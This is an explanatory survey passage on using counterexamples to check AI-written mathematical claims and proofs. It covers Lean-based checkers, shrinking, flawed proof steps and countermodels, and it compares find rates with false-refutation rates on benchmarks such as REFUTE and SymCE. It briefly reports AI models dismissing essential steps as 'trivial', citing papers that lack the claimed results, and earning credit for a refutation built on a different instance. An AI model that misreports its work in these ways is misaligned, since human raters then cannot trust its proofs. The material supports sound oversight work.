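People still use these tools, often in combination. The system in *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) generates large numbers of conjectures and filters out false ones with Quickcheck, calling the slower Nitpick only when Quickcheck finds no counterexample. Spurious counterexamples are still a problem. *crush* (2026) describes a tool that translates Lean statements for an SMT solver and solves 709 of 754 test problems. The tool doesn't yet tell users whether a counterexample from the solver is true or spurious, which the paper lists as future work.

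### A model proposes and a program checks

All these tools need someone to describe where to look. A language model can use what it has read to suggest an unusual function or a formula that no generator would produce. It can also be wrong, so a checker has to test the suggestion. In the propose-and-check loop, the model proposes an instance, and the checker tests whether it satisfies the claim's hypotheses and then whether it violates the conclusion. If the instance fails either test, the model can use the result in its next attempt.

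The benchmark REFUTE, from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), tests counterexamples with a script that confirms the input is allowed, then checks that the program gives the wrong output for it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models with a separate checker for each theorem. When Lean is the checker, the model also has to write a proof that its instance refutes the claim.

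Without a checker, a model may call a claim false just because it failed to prove it. The instructions for the theorem-proving system in *h1* (2026) forbid this. They allow the model to switch to a disproof only if it has either a concrete counterexample that it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation, and they rule out relying on a half-remembered result from the literature. They also tell the model to negate the entire original theorem, keeping every hypothesis.

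A counterexample can also show that the plan for a long proof went wrong. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on different parts of a proof and a coordinator reads their reports. An agent that believes its part is false must supply a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. The coordinator can then correct the false statement or discard the part of the plan that relied on it.

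Even a perfect checker tests only the claim it receives. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Their programs flagged 398 problems with machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as concrete values that disprove the stated theorem. The causes of the defects they describe include missing hypotheses and Lean's conventions. For example, Lean sets both 2 − 3 and 2/0 equal to 0 when working with non-negative whole numbers.

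Suppose a model claims that subtracting b from a and then adding b always gives back a. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but if the translation uses Lean's natural numbers, a = 2 and b = 3 is a counterexample, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 and so 2 − 3 + 3 as 3. A rater who sees only that Lean accepted the refutation will miss the error unless they work out the sum by hand.

### CRAFT

A model can also use the checker's result to correct its verdict on a claim. *CRAFT* (2026), short for "Counterexample-guided Repair And Falsification of Theorems", first asks a language model whether a claim is true, false or uncertain, and why. A program then searches for concrete counterexamples. If it finds one, the model can use it to change its verdict or repair the claim, for instance by adding a missing hypothesis. The same program then tests the repaired claim. If the search finds no counterexample,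 the model may be prompted to reconsider a verdict of "false".

The test used 50 claims from 25 families in machine learning and optimisation. Feedback from the search improved or preserved the accuracy of all seven models. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, rose from 78% to 94%. The test was small, so each claim counts for two percentage points, and it covered only claims that a program can test. The search found no counterexamples to the benchmark's 25 standard repairs, but this does not prove them correct.

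CRAFT's results depend on how well the program searches. A weak search that finds no counterexample could lead a model to drop a correct verdict of "false", and a rater reading the revised answer would see no sign of the change.

Two experiments outside mathematics suggest that the concrete case is what makes the feedback useful. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model answered questions about what a machine had to do under a set of written requirements, and had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer. Its final accuracy depended on what it received after a rejection:

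| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar gap for regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Models that received diagnostic counterexamples produced a correct pattern within four turns in 90% of tasks, compared with less than 30% for generic self-correction or an error signal alone. Both experiments tested models repairing their own answers, so they don't show whether a concrete case helps a lay rater as much.

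### Learning to Disprove

Theorem collections consist mostly of true statements, so they offer little practice in finding counterexamples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, create practice problems by removing a hypothesis from a proven theorem. If the theorem has hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ and conclusion C, and they remove Hⱼ, the task is to find an x that satisfies the other hypotheses but makes C(x) false.

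Removing a hypothesis can make a true claim false. For example, every whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 12, but the claim is false without the condition about 4. The number 18 refutes the new claim but not the original, because 18 isn't divisible by 4. Other claims stay true when a hypothesis is removed. Every whole number divisible by both 12 and 6 is divisible by 4, with or without the condition about 6.

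A counterexample to the new claim must violate the removed hypothesis. If it satisfied that hypothesis too, the original theorem would apply and the conclusion would hold.

Li and colleagues use this fact to give the models a second reward. The main reward is for a Lean proof that the instance refutes the new claim. Most early attempts don't earn it, so a model trained on it alone would have little to learn from. The second reward is for proving that the instance violates the removed hypothesis, which is necessary for a counterexample but not sufficient. In the divisibility example, 10 would earn the second reward because it is not divisible by 4, but it would not earn the main reward because it is not divisible by 6 either.

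Their own example is a sequence of whole numbers, negatives included, in which each term from the fifth onwards depends on the previous four:

> x(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) + x(n − 3) − x(n − 4).

The theorem is that if x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. This follows because x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103. Without the condition on x(13), a counterexample must have x(14) = 523, so x(13) must be 420. One such sequence repeats the ten numbers −267, 211, 375, 420, 523, 267, −211, −375, −420, −523.

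An earlier draft of the paper got this example wrong. The task was to find a sequence in which x(14) is *not* 523, and the draft labelled a model's answer with x(14) = 0 as correct. That sequence satisfies the remaining hypotheses and the conclusion, so it is a confirming instance. The October 2026 version corrects the task and includes a warning not to treat the old answers as evidence of how the models perform on it.

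#### Training and results

The method generated about 575,000 problems for two small models. Qwen3 8B proposed a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B then tried to write a Lean proof from it. In each round of training, both models learned from the attempts that Lean had checked.

Li and colleagues held out 3,000 problems to measure the effect of the auxiliary reward. Models trained with both rewards solved about 49% of these problems in one try and 54% within nine tries, compared with 43% and 47% for models trained with only the main reward. Performance levelled off after about half of the training data, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the generated problems were redundant.

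They then compared the trained pair with nine other models on three new benchmarks. For the first, another model translated 1,058 problems from the earlier benchmark CounterMath into Lean. These problems come from four textbooks of counterexamples. The second contains about 3,000 intermediate steps from attempts to prove theorems. The third contains about 3,000 unprovable Lean statements produced by translating ordinary mathematical problems. Each cell gives the number of problems the trained pair solved, followed by the highest number for any other model.

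| Benchmark | One try | Four tries | Nine tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 222 against 127 | 274 against 200 | 302 against 224 |
| Steps in proofs | 213 against 144 | 260 against 210 | 295 against 234 |
| Translated statements | 174 against 111 | 255 against 198 | 313 against 249 |

The trained pair solved 21% of the textbook problems on one try, and 7% and 6% of the problems in the other two sets. The benchmarks contain inaccuracies, and a model could not solve a mistranslated problem whose claim is true, so these percentages don't measure how often the pair refutes false claims. Li and colleagues report numbers of problems solved instead of percentages because of these inaccuracies. The competing models date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the comparison is better evidence that the training method works than of what AI systems can now refute.

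Most of the improvement came from writing better proofs. Before training, the two models solved 14.1% of the textbook problems on one try. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 15.2%, training only the one that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%, and training both raised it to 20.9%. A system that only has to substitute numbers might therefore gain much less from this training.

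#### When the proof uses a different instance

The proof-writing model often didn't use the counterexample it was given. In one earlier attempt, the proposing model suggested a repeating sequence, and the proof-writing model replaced it with a sequence that was zero everywhere except at four places and didn't follow the rule. Lean rejects a proof like that, but it accepts a valid proof that uses a different counterexample from the one proposed, so the proposing model may get credit for a counterexample that doesn't work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting feedback is inaccurate and expect larger models to reduce the problem.

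This matters more to a lay rater than the score does. A screen might show the first model's instance in plain language beside a message that Lean has verified the refutation, even though the proof concerns a different instance. The program can prevent this by inserting the displayed instance into the Lean statement before anyone writes a proof, or by extracting the instance from the finished proof and displaying that.

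### Choosing a case that a person can use

The first counterexample a program finds is often needlessly complicated. On the documentation page *Plausible.Tactic*, Lean's random tester refutes the claim that every even number is less than 100 with the number 258, when 100 would have been enough. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a random tester refuted a claim about search trees, which store data in a branching structure, with a tree of 31 nodes when only one of them was needed.

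*Shrinking* is the usual remedy. The program generates simpler versions of the failing case and tests them one at a time. When one also fails, the program immediately starts again from that one, and it stops when none of the simpler versions fails.

Suppose a random tester refutes the claim about n² + n + 17 with n = 340. The value there is 115,957, and few people can see that it is not prime. A simple rule for shrinking a whole number n is to try 0 first, then n minus half of n, n minus a quarter of n and so on, up to n − 1, rounding each fraction down. The search then goes as follows:

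| Failing n | Value | Simpler numbers tried, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 115,957 = 17 × 6,821 | 0, 170 | 170 fails |
| 170 | 29,087 = 17 × 1,711 | 0, 85 | 85 fails |
| 85 | 7,327 = 17 × 431 | 0, 43 | 43 fails |
| 43 | 1,909 = 23 × 83 | 0, 22, 33 | 33 fails |
| 33 | 1,139 = 17 × 67 | 0, 17 | 17 fails |
| 17 | 323 = 17 × 19 | 0, 9, 13, 15, 16 | 16 fails |
| 16 | 289 = 17 × 17 | 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 | none fails |

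After 21 tests the program has replaced 340 with 16, the smallest counterexample. Shrinking doesn't guarantee this. If the program starts from n = 39, where the value is 1,577 = 19 × 83, the same rule moves to 20, where the value is 437 = 19 × 23. It stops there because the simpler numbers it tries next, 0, 10, 15, 18 and 19, all give primes. It never tries 16 or 17, which are smaller counterexamples. When the numbers are this small, the program can find the smallest counterexample by counting up from 0 after shrinking.

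The program also has to retest the hypotheses at every shrinking step. Suppose it is checking the false claim that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, and the first counterexample it finds is 45. If it retested only the conclusion, it would shrink 45 to 0 immediately, because 0 is not prime. But 0 is neither odd nor greater than 1, so shrinking would replace a genuine counterexample with a misapplied one. Keles and colleagues warn of this problem for shrinking methods that work separately from the generator. Methods that rerun the generator with simpler random choices preserve any conditions it enforces, but in tests by Keles and colleagues, QuickCheck's separate method was usually faster and gave counterexamples of comparable quality.

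#### Boundary cases

Numbers such as 0 and 1, empty lists and pairs of equal values are worth testing separately, because people often forget them when stating a claim. For example, the claim that the square of a whole number is always larger than the number fails only at 0 and 1. Those cases refute the claim and suggest restricting it to numbers greater than 1.

A rater may dismiss a boundary case like this as a technicality, and sometimes the context does exclude it, so it helps to look for a counterexample away from the boundary too. There isn't always one, since the claim that doubling a whole number always makes it larger fails only at 0. But the claim that squaring a whole number always gives an even number fails at every odd number, and a rater who sees 3 × 3 = 9 has no reason to suspect that it fails only at 1.

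Boundary cases are poor choices for confirming a claim. For example, a + b equals a × b when a and b are both 0 or both 2, but 2 + 3 is 5 and 2 × 3 is 6. Numbers that differ from each other and are not 0 or 1 usually illustrate a claim better.

#### Showing why the case fails

Even a small counterexample can be hard to understand if the program doesn't show the values that refute the claim. QuickCheck can refute claims about functions, but its original version printed each function only as the word "function" in brackets. Claessen and Hughes note that the user learns that the claim is false but not why.

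The manual for Nitpick in Isabelle gives an example of a false claim that uses the expression "the y that has property P". In the counterexample, two of three elements have the property, so there is no single such y, and the expression may stand for any element, including the one without the property. The basic output lists which elements have the property but not which one the expression stands for. An extra option prints that value too, so the reader can see where the claim fails.

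## Testing one step of a proof or argument

A rater who can't follow a whole proof may still be able to test one line of it. But whether a line such as "so n² − 1 is divisible by 8" is true depends on what the proof has already assumed about n, so the rater first needs those assumptions written out as hypotheses.

### Turning a step into a claim

Take a short proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd number n:

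1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
3. Either k or k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. So n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

To test line 4, we take the theorem's hypothesis and lines 1 to 3 as hypotheses and line 4 as the conclusion. In general, if the theorem has hypotheses H₁ to Hₘ and the proof has reached line Lⱼ, the claim to test is

> for every x, if H₁(x), …, Hₘ(x) and L₁(x), …, Lⱼ₋₁(x), then Lⱼ(x).

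The proof-step benchmark in *Learning to Disprove* contains problems of this kind. Here n = 7 and k = 3 give 48 = 4 × 3 × 4, which is divisible by 8, so this is a confirming instance.

Suppose a program tests line 4 but leaves out the assumption that n is odd. It will find n = 4, where n² − 1 = 15, and report that the step is false. This counterexample is misapplied because 4 is not odd. Keeping an assumption too long causes the opposite error. If the proof assumes n is even for one case only, and the program keeps that assumption in the next case, it will never try the odd numbers that might show a later line is false.

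In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and then check the modules one at a time. They tested this on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. The method found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with 54% when the model read the original proof, and about the same share of objections matched a referee's in both cases. The rewritten proof may not match the original, so they also describe an optional step in which a model compares the two and repairs differences.

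Identifying the premises that a step relies on is harder. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested whether models could name the equations that justify each step of a proof. In most errors, the models correctly marked the step as valid but named the wrong equations.

A step can fail because its conclusion is false or because its stated reason doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose a proof contains the line "n³ − n is even, so it is divisible by 3". Trying different whole numbers for n won't produce a counterexample, because n³ − n is always divisible by 3. But the stated reason relies on the claim that every even number is divisible by 3, which 4 refutes. This counterexample shows that the reason is inadequate, but it doesn't test whether n³ − n is divisible by 3.

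Barkallah and colleagues give a real example from an olympiad problem. An AI-written solution had shown that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. It later treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second, so the first does not imply the second. The problem's other conditions might still rule out such a set, in which case the stronger statement would be true but unproved.

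Testing only the stated reason also works for a proof by contradiction, which begins by supposing that the theorem is false. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction supposes that p² = 2q² for some positive whole numbers p and q. No such numbers exist, so no instance can meet all the hypotheses and refute a later line. But a rater can still test a faulty inference such as "p² is divisible by 4, so p is divisible by 4" on its own, and p = 2 refutes it.

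### Local and global counterexamples

*Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64, is a dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about the history of one theorem. It distinguishes *local counterexamples*, which refute a step of the proof, from *global counterexamples*, which refute the theorem itself.

The theorem in the dialogue is that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The proof removes one face, stretches the rest flat, cuts it into triangles and removes these one by one. It relies on each removal taking away either one edge, or two edges and a corner. A student objects that removing a triangle from the middle takes away no edges or corners. This is a local counterexample because it refutes that step, while the cube still satisfies the formula. Another student proposes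 a global counterexample, a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

A global counterexample can also help locate the error in a proof. If the theorem fails for some instance, and every line of the proof is a statement about that instance, at least one line must be false for it. For example, a faulty proof that n² + n + 17 is always prime might begin by claiming that n(n + 1) and 17 have no common factor. When n = 16, n(n + 1) is 16 × 17, which is divisible by 17, so the first line is false.

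### A wrong proof of a true theorem

A counterexample to one step of a proof (a local counterexample) may not be a counterexample to the theorem (a global one). Suppose a model gives this proof that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n: "n³ − n = n(n² − 1), and this is divisible by 3 because n² − 1 is divisible by 3." The rater can compute both quantities for small values of n and find that the step fails at n = 3, where n² − 1 is 8, even though n³ − n is 24, which is divisible by 3.

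| n | n² − 1 | Divisible by 3? | n³ − n | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | **no** | 24 | yes |
| 4 | 15 | yes | 60 | yes |
| 5 | 24 | yes | 120 | yes |
| 6 | 35 | **no** | 210 | yes |

The step is false at n = 3, because 8 is not divisible by 3, so the rater should conclude that the proof is wrong as written. But the theorem holds at n = 3, because 24 is divisible by 3. Anyone who offers n = 3 as a refutation of the theorem has confused the theorem with the step.

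A false step in a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is true. The same false line, that n² − 1 is always divisible by 3, could appear in a proof that n² + 2 is always divisible by 3, since n² + 2 = (n² − 1) + 3. That theorem is false, and n = 3 refutes it too, because 9 + 2 = 11. A rater who knows only that the step fails at n = 3, where n² − 1 = 8, still has to test the theorem separately.

The proof about n³ − n is easy to repair. The step fails only when n is a multiple of 3, and then n³ − n is divisible by 3 because n is one of its factors. Otherwise n is 3k + 1 or 3k − 1 for some whole number k, so n² − 1 is 9k² + 6k or 9k² − 6k, and both are divisible by 3.

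Wrong proofs of true theorems are common enough that raters will see them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. Experts confirmed errors in 26 of the 1,395 proofs. No proposition had errors in all three of its proofs, and the model eventually produced a proof without identified errors for every proposition. An automated check found no errors in a single run by each of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

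Research papers can also contain mistakes that leave their main conclusions intact. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the checking system OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. Barkallah and colleagues collected papers whose authors had announced corrections. One author reported correcting a lemma without any change to the main results, but another reported that a lemma's proof was wrong and that nobody now knew whether the main result was true.

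### Faults that no instance exposes

Testing a line of a proof on specific instances can show that the line is false, but not that a true line is unjustified. A proof can fail to establish its conclusion even if every line is true.

The simplest fault of this kind is a true line with no justification. A model might assert that n³ − n is "clearly" divisible by 3, and the claim will hold for every integer the rater tries. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which examined olympiad solutions by early reasoning models, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that in research-level proofs a model often adds a single simplifying assumption or incorrect claim, sometimes presenting it as a well-known result. Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, so agreement between two models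 is not enough to show that a step is correct.

Testing examples also cannot detect circular reasoning. One circular argument is: "n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so their difference is divisible by 3. They leave the same remainder because n³ − n is divisible by 3." Both sentences are true for every n, but each relies on the other. A program can detect this if each line of the proof lists the other lines it relies on. Barkallah and colleagues require such a list and do not allow loops in it.

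A missing case is slightly different, because an instance can expose it once someone states what the proof left unsaid. Suppose a proof about n³ − n covers only n = 3k + 1 and n = 3k − 1. Everything in it is true, and so is the theorem, but the proof is complete only if every whole number has one of those two forms, and n = 3 has neither. Models also skip cases by adding a hypothesis. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) describe solutions that assumed a graph was finite when the problem was about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and links).

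The last fault is an appeal to a theorem that does not apply. Fermat's little theorem states that if p is prime, nᵖ − n is divisible by p for every whole number n. The claim about n³ − n is the case p = 3. Suppose a model uses the theorem to conclude that n⁵⁶¹ − n is always divisible by 561. The theorem doesn't apply, because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is not prime, but the conclusion is true for every n. A rater would never find the mistake by testing values of n, but would find it immediately by checking whether 561 is prime. The same misuse with 4 in place of 561 would give a false conclusion, since 2⁴ − 2 = 14 is not divisible by 4.

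When a proof cites a published result, someone may have to read the source. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some AI solutions in First Proof's second batch cited papers that did not contain the claimed results.

### False statements and gaps in AI-written proofs

How useful it is to test steps with instances depends on how many errors in AI-written proofs are false statements and how many are gaps. The main expert-annotated collections don't provide a reliable division. Several record only how good each proof is:

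- In Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), *The Open Proof Corpus*, judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect and gave short reasons.
- Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 proofs from 0 to 7.
- Gonzalez and colleagues had experts score more than 1,300 university-level proofs from 0 to 1 and mark where the errors were.

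Schmitt and colleagues asked graders to classify errors. Logical errors were the most common and appeared in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. But this category covers both unfounded assumptions, which may be true, and incorrect implications. Graders also often disagreed about the categories.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, come closer to the needed distinction between false statements and gaps. They annotated 90 olympiad solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly using categories from *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025). "Inventing wrong facts" and "calculation mistakes" are false statements, and "proposal without verification" is a gap. However, their "wrong logical conclusion" category covers any mathematical error that fits no other category, and a circular argument or a generalisation from a few examples can end in either a true or a false statement.

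Weak evidence suggests that gaps are common. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors of ten models into ten types, and four types dominated: logical violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. A logical violation is an invalid deduction, such as concluding a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d, which fails for a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5. The other three mostly describe missing justification. But Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the types, and people checked only its pass/fail verdicts. Gemini was also very strict, sometimes calling a proof incomplete for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem, so it may have overcounted gaps.

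Some other percentages are easy to misread as an answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), 35% of the items in one test set contain a logical gap, but the researchers inserted the errors deliberately and favoured gaps because they were easy to control. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps automatically by translating them into Lean, so a failed translation can look like a false step. When a judge reread steps that had failed because of translation problems, it considered 77% to 93% of them sound, depending on the type of failure.

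Experts could make a better estimate by sorting the 24 referee-found errors, since Barkallah and colleagues quote each faulty passage and describe what is wrong with it. One of their published examples is an incorrect definition, and another is a key relation asserted without calculation or argument. A sample this small would give only a rough share, and that share would need updating. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best system passed nine of ten problems in First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, where a pass allowed minor errors that are easy to correct.

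### Countermodels for logical arguments

An argument in words can be tested in the same way as a step in a proof. Its premises are the hypotheses, and an instance is a whole situation, real or imaginary. A *countermodel* is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Consider this argument:

> All surgeons are doctors. Some doctors are musicians. So some surgeons are musicians.

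We can build a countermodel one person at a time.

1. The conclusion has to be false, so nobody can be both a surgeon and a musician.
2. The second premise requires a doctor who is a musician. Call him Omar. By step 1, he can't be a surgeon.
3. The first premise is already true, because there are no surgeons who aren't doctors. But there are no surgeons at all yet, and a rater may feel that this is cheating. So we add Ruth, who is a surgeon.
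4. The first premise makes Ruth a doctor, and step 1 means that she isn't a musician.

| | Surgeon | Doctor | Musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | no |
| Omar | no | yes | yes |

Every surgeon here is a doctor, and one doctor is a musician, but the only surgeon is not. The argument is therefore invalid.

Like a local counterexample, the countermodel shows only that the reasons given are not enough to prove the conclusion. The conclusion is still true, because some surgeons do play music in the real world. People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion.

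### When a small countermodel must exist

We can sometimes know in advance how large a countermodel needs to be. A logic has the *finite model property* if every invalid argument it can express has a countermodel with finitely many things in it.

One simple example is monadic first-order logic (here without a symbol for "is the same thing as"), which covers arguments that only sort things by their properties, using words such as "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". With k properties, there are 2ᵏ kinds of people, since each person either has or lacks each property. Given any countermodel, however large, we can keep one person of each kind that occurs in it and remove the rest. Each sentence in the argument stays true or stays false, because its truth depends only on which kinds of people occur. So an invalid argument always has a countermodel with at most 2ᵏ people.

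For surgeons, doctors and musicians, k is 3 and the limit is eight people. Worlds differ only in which of the eight kinds of people they contain, and each must contain at least one kind, so there are only 2⁸ − 1 = 255 worlds to check. If none of them is a countermodel, the argument is valid. The limit doesn't hold for arguments that involve counting, because whether "there are at least three surgeons" is true depends on how many people of each kind there are, as well as which kinds occur.

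Many countermodels are much smaller than this limit. Removing people never makes a true "all" or "no" sentence false, so an argument like the one about surgeons needs only one person for each "some" sentence that has to be true. Here there are two such sentences, "some doctors are musicians" and, to satisfy the rater, "some people are surgeons."

Arguments about relations between things can be harder. The finite model property still holds if a sentence never needs more than two variables, as the logician Michael Mortimer proved in 1975. It can fail with three:

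> Every event had an earlier event. If one event was earlier than a second, and the second was earlier than a third, the first was earlier than the third. So some event was earlier than itself.

The argument is invalid, but no finite world is a counterexample. In a finite world where the premises are true, if we start from one event and keep moving to an earlier one, we eventually return to an event we have already visited, and the second premise then makes that event earlier than itself. The integers, with "smaller than" in place of "earlier than", satisfy both premises, but no integer is smaller than itself.

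A lay rater can follow this infinite countermodel, but a program that tries only finite worlds will never find it. Even when a finite countermodel exists, we can't always calculate in advance how large a world the program must try. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether it has a finite countermodel. If we could compute a size limit for each argument, checking every world up to that limit would be such an algorithm.

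## How often models refute false claims, and how often they "refute" true ones

A system that looks for counterexamples can miss a false claim or claim to refute a true one. The *find rate* is the share of false claims for which the system produces a genuine counterexample. The *false-refutation rate* is the share of true claims that it wrongly declares refuted.

A rater needs both the find rate and the false-refutation rate. A program that never reports anything has a rate of 0% on both. A language model that attaches a supposed counterexample to every claim may have a high find rate, but its false-refutation rate is 100%.

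### A hundred claims, ten of them false

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rater receives 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a second model looks for counterexamples. The model correctly refutes 50% of the false claims and offers no counterexample to the rest. It also wrongly "refutes" 10% of the true claims.

| | Claims | Refuted | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10 | 5 | 5 |
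| True claims | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| All claims | 100 | 14 | 86 |

The rater sees 14 refutations, and only 5 (36%) are genuine. The second model wrongly refutes only one true claim in ten, but there are nine times as many true claims as false ones, so it produces more wrong refutations than genuine ones.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, f the find rate and r the false-refutation rate, the share of refutations that are genuine is

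> pf / (pf + (1 − p)r).

The ratio of genuine to wrong refutations is p/(1 − p) times f/r, which here is 1/9 × 5, or 5 to 9. Either doubling the find rate f or halving the false-refutation rate r would double this ratio and raise the genuine share of refutations to 53%.

The share of refutations that are genuine also depends on how often the claimant is wrong. If 50 of the 100 claims were false, 25 of 30 refutations would be genuine, but if only 2 were false, about one in eleven would be. So the more reliable a model's claims are, the less a rater should trust the same imperfect system when it refutes one.

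### The first measurements

The benchmark REFUTE, from *Can Language Models Falsify?*, consists of 324 wrong programs that people submitted to programming contests in 2024 and early 2025. Each program amounts to a false claim that it gives the right output for every allowed input, and the model has to find an input for which it doesn't. To get hard cases, the researchers preferred programs that had passed many tests before failing one, and they discarded 58 that failed on random inputs within a minute.

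OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the five models, refuted 8.6% of the programs when asked to. No model reached 9% by prompting or running code without a correct program to compare against. With one, o3-mini reached 9.3%. The researchers estimate that o3-mini could solve about 48% of these problems from scratch. Their estimate uses chess-style ratings, in which a model rated r solves a problem rated p with probability 1/(1 + 10^((p − r)/400)), or 50% when the ratings are equal. The estimate is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to how often it finds counterexamples.

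In another test, the models had to write a slow but simple reference program, run random inputs through it and the program being checked, and report the first input on which the outputs differed. On average, 35% of attempts ended with a wrong counterexample. In 86% of those, the reference program was wrong, and in the rest the input broke the rules of the problem. Every program in REFUTE is wrong, so a rater who believed these models would have reached the right verdict from an invalid counterexample. REFUTE also can't measure how often models "refute" correct programs, because it contains none.

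Most of the 1,216 statements in CounterMath are labelled true. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!*, took the statements from Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology and analysis. They asked models to judge each statement and checked whether the models used examples to do so. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 60.1 out of 100 for its verdicts.

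That score is a macro F1, which merges the two kinds of error. For the verdict "false", F1 combines the share of the model's "false" verdicts that are correct with the share of false statements it catches. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "true". On a set of 50 true and 50 false statements, a model that only errs by calling 20 true statements false gets the same macro F1 as one that only errs by calling 20 false statements true, although the first has a false-refutation rate of 40% and the second 0%.

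GPT-4o compared each example with the textbook's and judged about 40% of o1-preview's to be full matches. When people checked 100 cases, they agreed with 93.5% of GPT-4o's comparisons. But a genuine counterexample that differs from the textbook's might not count as a match, so the 40% figure also doesn't measure how often the model found a counterexample. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these two studies.

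### Find rates on SymCE

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* introduced SymCE in October 2026, a collection of 4,707 false claims, each with its own checker. Removing one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems in algebra, number theory and real analysis, much as Li and colleagues did in *Learning to Disprove*, gave 18,262 candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reject trivial or badly posed candidates, then write a Python checker and propose a counterexample for each of the others.

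The checker returns "true" or "false" for each remaining hypothesis and for the statement that the conclusion fails. A counterexample makes all of them true. For the claim that every whole number divisible by 6 is divisible by 12, it would return "true, true" for 18 and "true, false" for 24. The model being tested answers with one line of Python, and the prompt describes the kind of object required, such as a single whole number.

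The researchers held out 201 claims for testing. The table shows how often each commercial model refuted a claim on one try, and how often at least one of eight tries succeeded. The researchers didn't run the eight-try test on two of the models.

| Model | One try | Eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 47% | 77% |
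| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | not run |
| DeepSeek Pro | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 42% | 64% |

Oddly, a model sold as a light version came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro came near the bottom. When the collection was being built, Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced a counterexample to every test claim that the checker accepted, with up to five retries. The scores probably depend partly on whether a model writes its answer in exactly the form the checker expects. If so, they understate how often these models can think of a counterexample. But the test contains few very difficult claims, because it leaves out every false claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't refute. It also includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

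### Training on counterexamples alone

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,506 false claims, in which the checker scored each attempt and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. The model's find rate on one try was 30% before training, 35% after imitation and 50% after reinforcement learning. In four repetitions of the training, the final rate averaged 49% or 46%, depending on how the checker scored attempts.

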